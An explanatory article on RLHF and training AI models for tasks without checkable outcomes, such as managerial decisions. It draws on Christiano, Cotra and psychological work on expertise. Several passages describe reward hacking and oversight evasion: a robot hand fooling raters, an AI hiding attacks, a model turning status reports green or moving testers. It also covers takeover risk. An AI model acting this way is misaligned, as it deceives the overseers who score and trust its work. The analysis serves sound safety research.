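# Can human feedback teach AI models managerial judgement and other tasks without checkable outcomes?

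## How does a model learn from human feedback, and what makes a task uncheckable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training an AI model on people's opinions of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but it doesn't teach the model to answer questions well. Developers work on that in a second stage, called post-training. In much of this stage, they give the model tasks, score its outputs, and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

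For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for instance by running the code that the model wrote. Other tasks have no adequate automatic check of success. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called these fuzzy tasks, which might have no single crisp, correct answer. Most managerial judgement is of this kind, because managers decide about people, priorities and resources under uncertainty, and the results come late and depend on many other factors.

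Suppose a head of operations asks a language model what to do about the warehouse software her company is building, which is four months late. She can cancel the project, add staff, or cut its scope so that a smaller version ships sooner. Training a model to answer her well requires someone or something to score its answers.

### From opinions to a score

RLHF in its present form became popular in 2017, and the first experiments did not involve text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and video-game players by showing people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. They wanted to teach tasks that people can judge but not necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human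 time, without anyone having to define a backflip in terms of joints and forces.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They called the result InstructGPT. Their procedure is a good example because they published its details.

The researchers began with demonstrations. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. This gave them a starting model that at least attempted the task. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and a rater (a person who judges a model's outputs) ranked between four and nine of them. One ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. The training set for this step covered 33,000 prompts,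 and a team of about 40 contractors did the work.

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare more consistently than they score, which is one reason to ask raters to rank answers even though a mark out of ten would be simpler. Another is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert describes as a core intuition behind the method in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Lambert also cautions that the winning answer only has to beat the others shown. If all the answers to the head of operations recommend foolish plans, the rater still picks the least foolish, and the model can still learn something from the choice.

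No team of raters could judge every answer a model writes during training, so the researchers fitted a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual way to fit it rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

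The expression on the right is the logistic function, which equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose answer A advises the head of operations to cut the scope and answer B advises her to add six developers. The reward model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.6. The gap is 1.2, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)) is about 0.77, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 77%. If the rater picks A, training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, which had a predicted chance of only 23%, training narrows the gap with a push more than three times as strong. The error that training tries to reduce is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.26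 for A and 1.46 for B.

Over many comparisons, the gap between the two answers' scores settles where the predicted share of raters who prefer A matches the real share. If 70 raters in 100 prefer A, the gap settles at ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If 95 in 100 prefer A, it settles at about 2.94. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much money the advice would save. A gap of 2.94 may mean that A is far better, that A is slightly better in a way nearly everybody notices, or that nearly everybody is making the same mistake.

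Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their raters and tested them on the choices of the rest. The models predicted those choices correctly 69.6% of the time. Raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was not much room to do better.

The researchers then used the reward model to train the language model. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters took no part in this step, but through the reward model their few tens of thousands of rankings guided the language model's behaviour on questions that none of them had read.

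The procedure is also most fragile at this step. A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones people compared, and heavy training tends to push the language model away from those, towards answers that score too highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the natural logarithm of how many times as probable the answer is under the model in training as under the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as probable loses 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points, so a score of 1.8 becomes 1.5. The penalty guards against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

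Collecting new comparisons during training also helps. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, their model for playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Developers can therefore repeat the whole cycle, with new comparisons of outputs from the latest version of the model.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used raters' preferences both to train the model and to measure its success, but a separate group of raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Christiano, who co-wrote both studies, has doubts about how far such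 training can go.

### Scores that a program can compute

A verifiable reward replaces the rater and the reward model with a program that checks the language model's answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names mathematics and coding as the usual domains, where the program can, for example, compare an answer with a known solution. The language model tries a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The marking uses almost no resources, gives the same result every time, and is unaffected by how confident the answer sounds.

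How fast models improve at a task depends heavily on whether the results can be checked. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an excerpt from an article by The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that training on human grades had produced chatbots "very good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful". Software engineering was the exception, because a machine could check whether code worked and the models could improve by trial and error. This is a journalist's summary of an industry's experience, not a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is plausible.

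Even a perfect check may cover only part of what people want. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters but not whether the poem is any good. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* makes a similar point about correctness in general. Being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length.

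Checkable requests are also not typical of what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues found that about 18% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were for classification and question answering, which can be scored automatically fairly easily, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

### What stops anyone from checking the manager's decision

The head of operations could try to get a verifiable reward from her own project by following the model's advice and scoring it by the results. She would face three obstacles, each of which needs a different remedy.

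The most obvious thing that makes a task uncheckable is delay. A software test suite may finish in seconds, but a manager who cuts the scope of a warehouse software project today may learn in five months whether the smaller version shipped, and in two years whether the warehouses run better for it. Training needs scores for tens of thousands of answers and cannot wait two years for each. By then, the lead developer may have resigned or a big customer may have left, and either event could matter more than the manager's decision did. A rater who scores a model's advice on that decision now is therefore scoring a guess about the future.

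Ouyang and colleagues met a small version of this difficulty when they asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) treats such cases as part of a wider problem, which is that raters who see only some of the relevant facts cannot give informative feedback. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from raters who watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. The backflip training had worked because raters could see everything that mattered in the clip.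 Someone who rates advice on a late project sees only a page of text and can't see what happens in the months that follow.

In principle, a company could get around the delay by scoring a model's advice against decisions from five years ago, whose results it already knows. The second obstacle would remain, because nobody sees the results of the options not taken. If the manager cuts the scope and the smaller version ships in five months, whether she was right depends on what would have happened had she cancelled the project or added staff, and waiting longer won't reveal that. A programmer can run three candidate programs on the same tests and compare the results, but the company can't rerun the same project with a different decision.

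Records from other companies are of limited help because managers may add staff mainly to the projects in the worst trouble, and those projects will tend to end badly whether or not the extra people were useful. Experiments would avoid this problem, but few firms would cancel a promising project at random to get better data. Leike makes the same observation about a more serious case, that nobody wants to let an AI agent act just to learn whether its actions would harm someone.

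Even if the company could see how all three options would turn out, its people might still disagree about which was best. The finance director prefers cancellation because it saves the most cash. The head of sales has promised two customers the full version. The developers would happily give up features to avoid weekend work in the spring. None of them is wrong about the facts, so more evidence will not settle the disagreement.

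The reward model handles this third obstacle badly, because a 70 to 30 split between two answers produces the same score gap of 0.85 whether the minority misread the question or hold different priorities. *Lecture 8*, part of the teaching material that accompanies Lambert's book, lists several ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and have several dimensions, which the method reduces to one number. Adding raters averages out careless mistakes, but on a question of priorities it only establishes which side has the majority among the people hired.

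The choice of raters partly decides what counts as a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values at large. Casper and colleagues note that roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. People hired to judge everyday chatbot answers may weigh cash, promises and overtime quite differently from people whose project is late.

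Still, a good deal of the head of operations' work is checkable once she breaks it into parts.

| Part of the decision | Can a program score the model's answer? |
|---|---|
| The cost of six extra developers for five months, at $12,000 a month each | Yes, at once: $360,000 |
| Whether a staffing plan puts anyone on two full-time jobs in the same week | Yes, at once |
| The probability that the smaller version ships by 30 June | Yes, after 30 June, provided that she cuts the scope |
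| The probability that the full version ships by 30 June with extra staff | Only if she adds the staff |
| Whether to cancel, add staff or cut the scope | No |

Forecasts can be scored, although people often class them as judgement. One standard score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the model gives the software a 70% chance of shipping by 30 June, its penalty is 0.09 if the software ships by then and 0.49 if it does not. A single forecast is little evidence of skill, but a few hundred would show whether events the model rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Delay and the missing results of options not taken still make forecasts harder to check, but disagreement is hardly a problem as long as everyone accepts beforehand what "shipped" means. The choice among the three options has all three problems.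 A model can get the $360,000 right and forecast the dates well but still give her bad advice about which option to choose.

### Where human ratings stand in 2026

Developers still pay for people's opinions. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The section does not mention human ratings, but it is only two or three paragraphs long and leaves out most details. Some developers also use other AI models for part of the comparing. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models.

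The work that people do has changed more visibly. According to the article by The Verge and New York Magazine, no objective test exists for whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so AI companies set out to make such tests, paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for a job well done. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the task to designing the bar exam for lawyers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, an average of over $130 each.

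This work often produces a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. In training, a grader checks an answer against each criterion, and the weighted results combine into a single reward, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The score is easier to inspect than a bare preference. But the grader is commonly another language model, so, as *Autorubric* (2026) notes, the score is not verifiable in the way that a program's check is. For the late project, a rubric might give points for asking how much work remains and deduct points for treating money already spent as a reason to carry on. Somebody who knows such projects has to decide the criteria and their weights.

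## What difficulties did Paul Christiano see, and how do they bear on narrow domains?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 and now heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI models do what people intend. He never expected the method to be enough. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains that since 2015 he had favoured training models on people's judgement of how much they would like an action's consequences, but expected simple versions of this to run into trouble. One reason was that "evaluating consequences is hard." The other was that a capable model might behave well until it could do sudden, serious harm, which matters less for advice on a late project. He built the simple version anyway, at a time when most researchers thought that human ratings cost too much to be practical and so took no interest in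 the deeper problems.

Christiano's examples mostly involve pictures, toy blocks and particle accelerators, and rarely managers. They are still relevant to management and to narrow domains (specialised work in which few people can competently rate an answer), because in nearly all of them someone has to score work without being able to tell whether it is good.

### A judge who knows less than the model

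In 2016, Christiano asked how a judge should mark a model's work so that the model's best strategy is to do the task well. The judge studies a record of what the model did and gives a mark between 0 and 1, which serves as the reward. Christiano deliberately made the problem easier by assuming that the judge was smarter than the model and could use any tools she liked.

Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the model copies an existing one with a few changes. The model needs only one picture to do this, but the judge may have to compare the result with every existing picture to catch the copy. She may well give it a high mark, even though she is smarter than the model. She needs to know more than the model about what makes this particular drawing good, but the model has an advantage because its own computation produced the drawing.

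The same thing could happen to the head of operations with the late warehouse software. Suppose the model's advice to cut the scope closely follows a published account of how another company rescued its project, with the names and numbers changed. Unlike that company, hers can't run the old and new software side by side in its warehouses, so a smaller first version is useless. The model needed only one account to write this advice, but to catch the problem a rater would have to recognise the borrowed plan or know how warehouses switch systems. Somebody with 20 years in warehouse software might see the flaw at once, while a capable business graduate would probably miss it.

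Christiano's problem can arise much earlier in a narrow domain than in the future case people often discuss, where models surpass everyone. In a narrow domain, the model only has to know more than the person rating it.

A model can also learn to exploit raters' blind spots without having anything like an intention to deceive them. Suppose most raters trust a plan more when it has dated milestones, whether or not the dates are realistic. Answers with such dates will win more comparisons, so training will make them more common. This is a shared bias, an error that most raters make in the same direction, so hiring more raters of the same kind won't remove it.

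As a remedy, Christiano suggested training the model to produce, along with each drawing, the information that would most help the judge evaluate it, such as the existing pictures that most resemble it. But the model gets a higher mark when the judge likes the drawing, and the most useful information will sometimes make her like it less. He thought that training a model both to please the judge and to inform her would take a new method.

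He also considered alternatives to marks, such as imitation, where the model copies what a skilled person does. His example is a person who stacks blocks quickly into a tower that stays up 99% of the time. A clumsier model that copies her speed will knock the tower over every time. It would do better to stack slowly, but it can't learn that from her demonstrations because she never does it. The same problem arises in management. A veteran might get a customer to accept fewer features with one phone call because the customer has trusted her for ten years. The same call wouldn't work for a newcomer, who needs a slower approach that the veteran's record doesn't contain.

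The other alternative is to infer a person's goals from her behaviour and reward the model for serving them. An ambitious version tries to infer her deep, long-term values, which takes a sophisticated theory of human psychology and irrationality. A more modest version looks for near-term aims, such as getting a release out by June, and assumes that her actions are roughly right for achieving them. Both versions lack evidence about trade-offs the person has never had to make. If someone always builds a perfect tower, her behaviour doesn't show how much height she would give up for stability. Similarly, if a manager's projects have always shipped complete and on time, her record doesn't show whether she would rather drop features or miss the date. The modest version can also mistake errors for preferences. If a manager habitually keeps failing projects alive too long, the model may treat that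 habit as something she wants.

Christiano pointed out that a rule inferred from behaviour and used to score what the model does is just another judge, with all the same difficulties. It too has to determine whether the picture is a copy.

### Scoring a decision before its results are in

Christiano also wrote about slow results, the first obstacle the head of operations met. He argued that even in theory, no model can learn to handle arbitrarily long delays if it is rewarded only once the results arrive, and gave the example of effects that take 40 years to appear. The only real solution he saw was to build the overseer's expectations about the long term into the reward. Whoever scores an action then has to predict its results and judge how good they would be. He accepted that this limits the model, in some sense, to the competence of whatever does the scoring.

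However, the scorer can let the company carry out the decision, then use the early results in her prediction. Six weeks after the head of operations cuts the scope, she could know whether the two customers have accepted the smaller version and whether the lead developer is still there. She still couldn't know whether the warehouses will run better in two years, but her guess would be much better informed.

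Christiano's second worry was noise. If we estimated how a cup of coffee would affect Alice's life by predicting her happiness in a year with and without it, then subtracting, the errors in the two predictions would swamp any effect of the coffee. Business forecasts can fail in the same way. A rater might value the company at $50 million if it cuts the scope and $50.2 million if it adds staff, with a typical error of $2 million on each figure. If the errors are independent, the typical error on the difference is $2 million × √2, or about $2.8 million, which is 14 times the $200,000 difference.

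It is better to ask directly which option is preferable and by how much. Most of what makes the company's future uncertain, such as interest rates or a rival's plans, is the same under both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Christiano hoped that the error in a direct comparison would depend on how far apart the two options are, not on everything else that affects the outcome.

Christiano proposed turning this into a contest in which two models each propose an action, the judge compares them, and one model's gain is the other's loss. When neither model can improve its position, neither proposes anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. This modest guarantee holds up reasonably well even if the judge's preferences aren't fully consistent. But a rater who waits six weeks for early results still gets them only for the proposal that the company carried out.

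The third difficulty is that the model doesn't know exactly what its overseer values. To weigh the possibilities, it has to measure them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Suppose the model thinks the head of operations is equally likely to be short of cash or to have plenty. If she is short of cash, cutting the scope is worth $100,000 more to her than adding staff. If she has plenty, adding staff is worth $1 million more, partly because she would hardly miss the money. Measured in dollars, the average favours adding staff by $450,000.

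The result changes if the same preferences are measured in weekends of overtime. If she is short of cash, she would accept 200 weekends of overtime in her team to have the scope cut. If she has plenty, she would accept 50 to have the extra staff. The average now favours cutting the scope, by 75 weekends. Each unit gives the most influence to the version of her that cares least about that unit. Christiano advised choosing a unit whose value is fairly stable across the possibilities, such as a mixed basket of goods, and thinking hard whenever two sensible units give different answers. For a manager, this is a reason to tell the model what matters to her before asking what to do.

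### Two meanings of "narrow"

A narrow domain is a specialised kind of work. Narrow reinforcement learning is a way of giving rewards, and developers could use it for any kind of work.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasted narrow and broad reinforcement learning in a summary of Christiano's ideas. In narrow reinforcement learning, people reward a model frequently, according to how reasonable each choice looks to them. Christiano described its aim as roughly human-level behaviour from human-level oversight, and he was comfortable with it over short horizons. In broad reinforcement learning, people reward the model occasionally, according to how satisfied they are with the eventual consequences of its actions. They judge actions they can't understand by consequences they can observe.

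The two meanings combine freely, as they do in the late project.

| | Narrow reinforcement learning | Broad reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow domain** | A warehouse-software specialist rates this week's plan for moving the stock records | The company scores the model by how many orders the warehouses ship in two years |
| **General management** | An experienced manager rates this week's message to the team about overtime | The company scores the model by its profit in two years |

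Broad reinforcement learning is attractive for managerial judgement because nobody has to know why a decision was good, and the model might discover ways of running projects that no manager has thought of. But the score is always a stand-in for what people care about. If the company rewards the model for shipping on time, the model may learn to move testers to other work, because projects ship sooner when their faults come to light only after the scoring date. A specialist who rated the weekly decisions would at least see that the testers had been moved.

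Rating every decision also has a loophole. A reader of Cotra's summary asked whether a model trained this way might create situations that make its actions look especially reasonable, like a villain who arranges a public threat so that people can watch him defeat it. Suppose raters give marks out of ten. A model that ignores an early warning from a supplier might get 6 for what looks like an ordinary week and then 10 for a rescue, a total of 16. A model that deals with the warning quietly might get 7 both times, a total of 14.

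Christiano replied that it depends on how people calculate the reward. The most natural method is to ask how good the situation seems before and after each step, and to reward the change. If V(s) is a person's rating of situation s, the reward for moving from s₀ to s₁ is V(s₁) − V(s₀). Over several steps, the intermediate ratings cancel:

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] = V(s₂) − V(s₀)

Suppose a project is first rated 40 out of 100. If the model lets a crisis develop, the rating falls to 25 and then recovers to 44, so the rewards are −15 and +19. If it deals with the warning early, the rating rises to 42 and then 44, so the rewards are +2 and +2. Both total +4, so the model gains no extra reward by letting the crisis develop.

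The cancelling also creates a problem, which came up in the same exchange. Since only the first and last ratings count, the model is again learning to reach a situation that people rate highly, which narrow reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid. Christiano thought that optimising people's sense of how things are going was fine over short horizons. That seems right for two weeks of a software project, when a competent manager can follow how the team got from one state to the next. But over two years, she would see a good report at the end and have little idea what had produced it.

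A related idea has since become a training method called MONA, which rewards each step only on its merits at the time. In a discussion of MONA on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, host Daniel Filan explained that a model that tampered with its own scoring would have to spend effort now to collect high rewards later. If training never credits the earlier step with the later reward, that effort isn't rewarded unless the overseer happens to approve of it. Similarly, moving the testers would be rewarded only if a rater thought it sensible that week.

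Cotra's summary describes narrow techniques as safer because they keep the model close to what people already do, which also severely limits what the model can do. In a narrow domain, "human-level oversight" also has to mean oversight by a specialist. A company that asks general raters to score plans for moving stock records will get roughly a general rater's judgement, however many scores it collects.

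### Approve it or forbid it

A model trained more ambitiously will eventually recommend something that its overseers can't follow. In 2018 Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

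Another researcher asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't simply give low marks to whatever she didn't understand. He answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that acting on such patterns may be an important part of human intelligence. Experienced managers probably do it too. One of them may have learned to worry when a team stops complaining, and be right more often than not, without being able to say why. A rater who rejected every hunch that lacked a full explanation would throw out some of the best advice. Competitors might also accept that advice and do better, which would create pressure to accept it.

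The other researcher then suggested that the overseer consider how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would make mistakes, but so do people who make their own decisions. Christiano saw a difference, because a person who arrives at a sophisticated decision usually understands why it works, unless she was lucky or searched through an enormous number of possibilities. Training is such a search. It repeatedly adjusts the model to produce actions that score well, and some of those actions may score well only because of what the overseer can't see. Christiano's example was an AI that protects a computer system. If people reward it whenever they see no sign of an attack, it may learn to hide attacks instead of stopping them.

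The status report is the head of operations' equivalent of a security alarm. If a model is rewarded when the weekly report shows green, it can earn that reward by persuading teams to report fewer problems as well as by solving them. A rule based on experience doesn't protect her either, because although past projects with green reports may well have finished on time, nobody had yet trained a model to turn reports green. Christiano conceded that an overseer who trusts such patterns runs this risk even if she always scores the model's work without waiting for the outcome. If she refuses to trust them, she loses much of what a capable model could offer.

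Signing off and watching the consequences also assumes that people can tell when things have gone wrong and can then change course. Christiano doubted both in AXRP (2021). Asked why it would be hard to take work back from AI systems, he said people may have no comparably efficient way to get it done and may be unsure whether things are going well or badly. He was talking about a world with many more AI systems than people, but a company that has used a model to plan its projects for three years and has let its own planners go could face both problems on a smaller scale.

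The dilemma is less severe for most managerial advice than for particle accelerators. A recommendation to cut a project's scope is written in plain English, and people can usually follow the reasoning even if they can't tell whether it is right. But they can't see why the model produced this recommendation and reasoning instead of others it could have defended equally well, so a rater who understands every sentence may wrongly think she understands the decision.

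### Cotra's proposal to practise on specialised fields

In 2021 Cotra argued that researchers should start working on such problems with the models they already had. She was interested in models that could outperform at least some people at a fuzzy task. Health advice was a better test case than Go, where AI had far surpassed the best players but winning and losing provide all the feedback that training needs. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to continue a question in the style of a random internet user. It was hard to get the model to give the best advice it could, and hard to tell whether it had.

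She proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than one group of people and worse than another. They then look for ways to help the weaker group train the model as well as the stronger group could have. In medicine, the weaker group might be people without training and the stronger group doctors. The researchers must not use the doctors, or any data from them, to train the model. The doctors only check, at the end, whether the model's advice is as good as it would have been if they had trained it.

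This gives researchers an independent check on whether the training worked, which fuzzy tasks usually lack. Cotra also hoped that the results would carry over to models that overtake the best experts. If the same tools helped weaker groups at several levels of ability and in several fields, she saw no particular reason why they should stop working at that point, though she was very unsure what would happen.

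For the warehouse software, the weaker group could be business graduates and the stronger group people who have rescued such projects. The graduates would train the model with whatever help the researchers could devise, and the specialists would then compare its advice with advice from a model they had trained themselves. This test depends on the specialists having good judgement, which is harder to check than doctors' judgement. Doctors can often compare a diagnosis with later tests, but someone who has rescued six software projects may have been either skilful or lucky.

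John Wentworth, another researcher who works on making AI do what people intend, liked the proposal but thought that by far the most likely result was something designed to look good to human supervisors without being good. A project that measures its success entirely by human feedback will reward work for looking good, because people can't reliably evaluate outcomes.

Wentworth thought ordinary business already provided plenty of evidence. When an owner needs a contract, only she knows what she wants and only her lawyer knows the law. Together they have to produce a contract as good as one from an owner who is also a legal expert, which is much the same problem as sandwiching. He argued that people have been hiring lawyers for centuries without finding a good solution, and he expected the owner with legal expertise to get the better contract. He saw the same gap between product designers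 and engineers.

Cotra agreed that looking good without being good was a major danger, but she didn't agree that researchers would settle for it. A sandwiching experiment that really worked, she argued, would impress their colleagues more than another round of ordinary human feedback. The experiment's design gives her a stronger defence. If advice merely looks good to the business graduates, the specialists can expose it at the end, because nobody trained the model to please them. They will miss only the errors that they share with the graduates. Wentworth's contract example is more troubling for the training stage, because it suggests that even a cooperative expert and a motivated client with unlimited time to talk fail to pool what they know.

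Another reader raised the opposite worry, that the task might be too easy, because a developer who wants a model to give expert medical advice can train it on a large collection of such advice. Cotra's rule against using the experts' data makes sense for a researcher preparing for models that nobody can outdo, but a company that just wants a good adviser has no reason to follow it and should hire the specialists. Sandwiching becomes useful to such a company when specialists are too few or too expensive to rate thousands of answers, as is usual in a narrow domain.

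### How far better feedback can go

By 2023 Christiano had spent years listing the faults of human feedback, yet he defended it against people who thought the approach hopeless. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that almost all of their arguments apply to models beyond human level, without showing how far beyond. He granted that RLHF can remove behaviour that looks bad and leave behaviour that looks fine but isn't. He answered that researchers can study this problem deliberately by training a model with a weak overseer and having a stronger one check the results, much as in sandwiching.

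Christiano particularly wanted to see research on getting models to give more correct answers in fields where people can't easily judge the results and no other feedback on the finished work exists. He suggested giving the overseers better tools, or studying how well models carry over what they learn in fields with feedback to fields without it. He didn't mention managers, but much of the head of operations' work is also hard to judge and lacks other feedback.

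Later that year, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano discussed a problem that applies more directly to ordinary jobs. Language models get extremely rich feedback when they learn to predict text, because each predicted word can be checked. A month-long job offers far fewer checks. Christiano thought it quite plausible that the cost of supervision would, at worst, rise in proportion to the length of the task. A task of 160 working hours, or about a month, would then cost 160 times as much to supervise as a one-hour task. The last step of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts. If each had been a month-long project, the projects would have taken nearly 2,600 years in total. They could run at the same time, but few companies have that many late projects to train a model on.

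But he added that a model that predicts text well over very long stretches is already learning some of what an employee picks up over a month, since that context helps it predict what comes next. He also claimed only that slow feedback could delay progress significantly. Three years later he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down, so he no longer expected slow feedback to hold AI back for long.

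In the same interview, Christiano described what might happen if companies relied on broad reinforcement learning. AI systems would run businesses that deal mainly with other AI systems, and people would no longer understand what makes a marketing strategy or a trade good. They could still train the systems on the outputs they could observe, such as whether the business made money. Christiano considered this one of the two big risk factors in the most plausible scenarios of catastrophe. The head of operations is a long way from that situation, but she uses the same method whenever she scores the model on results because she can't assess the decision.

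His most recent verdict on better feedback is more favourable than this might suggest. According to Patel's summary of a second interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders (the people or other models that score a model's work in training) will help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves.

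Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, although he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He doesn't seem to have played down the risks of the company's methods, as a board member might have reason to do. He put the risk of AI systems disempowering humanity within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. His doubts about graders concern the control of systems far more capable than people. For a company that wants sound advice about warehouse software next year, "the next few generations" may be long enough, if it can find graders who can recognise good decisions.

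## How well do people judge managerial decisions?

A model trained on ratings learns its raters' mistakes as well as their good judgement. A company that wants sound advice on late projects therefore needs raters who can tell good managerial decisions from bad ones, and even experienced managers may not be able to. Psychologists have compared experts' judgements with later events since at least the 1950s, and have found skill in some professions but mostly misplaced confidence in others.

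### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both spent much of their careers studying intuition. Kahneman ran experiments in which people's intuitions failed, while Klein studied professionals whose intuitions worked, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. When they compared their views, they expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of earlier situations, and she knows what to do from what she learned in them.

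This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that predict what happens next. The expert must also have had enough practice, with good enough feedback, to learn those cues.

Fire commanders meet both conditions. A burning building very likely gives early signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander with more than ten years' experience has seen many fires. Klein found that commanders usually thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit showed similar skill in spotting dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it, but researchers who asked them about particular cases found cues that weren't yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A stock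 trader has much less to learn from, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect that information.

People can't tell from how confident they feel whether they have this kind of skill. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could foresee how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt as sure as before that he understood each candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality. This is a problem for anyone who rates a language model's advice, because the model can easily write a plan that fits together well.

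Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) separates the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they have learned. A learning environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches and wicked if it doesn't. Robin Hogarth's examples, which the blogger David Didau quotes, are a weather forecaster, who soon gets accurate feedback on her forecasts, and an emergency-room doctor, who typically sees only how a patient responds in the short term. Hogarth also describes a doctor in the early 20th century who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease.

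The decision about the late warehouse software meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. Some valid cues exist. For example, if the testers find more faults each week than the developers fix, the June date is probably in danger. But whether it is better to cut the scope or add staff depends on the particular team, customers and warehouses. Managers also get little practice at such decisions. A manager who faces one every two years will make ten in a 20-year career, and each time she will see the results of only the option she chose, months later.

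Her environment is also wicked in places. She can't find out whether a project she cancelled would have succeeded, so every cancellation may look like the right decision. If she decides that a developer is weak and gives him dull work and little help, his results will probably seem to prove her right. A person who rates advice for a living is even worse off, because he may never hear what happened to anyone who followed it. He could rate thousands of answers and become faster and more consistent without getting better at recognising good advice.

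However, few people are equally good or bad at every part of their job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a lead tester who has seen 200 software modules may estimate very well how long the next one will take to test, but be no better than others at judging whether the company should cancel the project. A company could get better ratings by asking her only about testing time.

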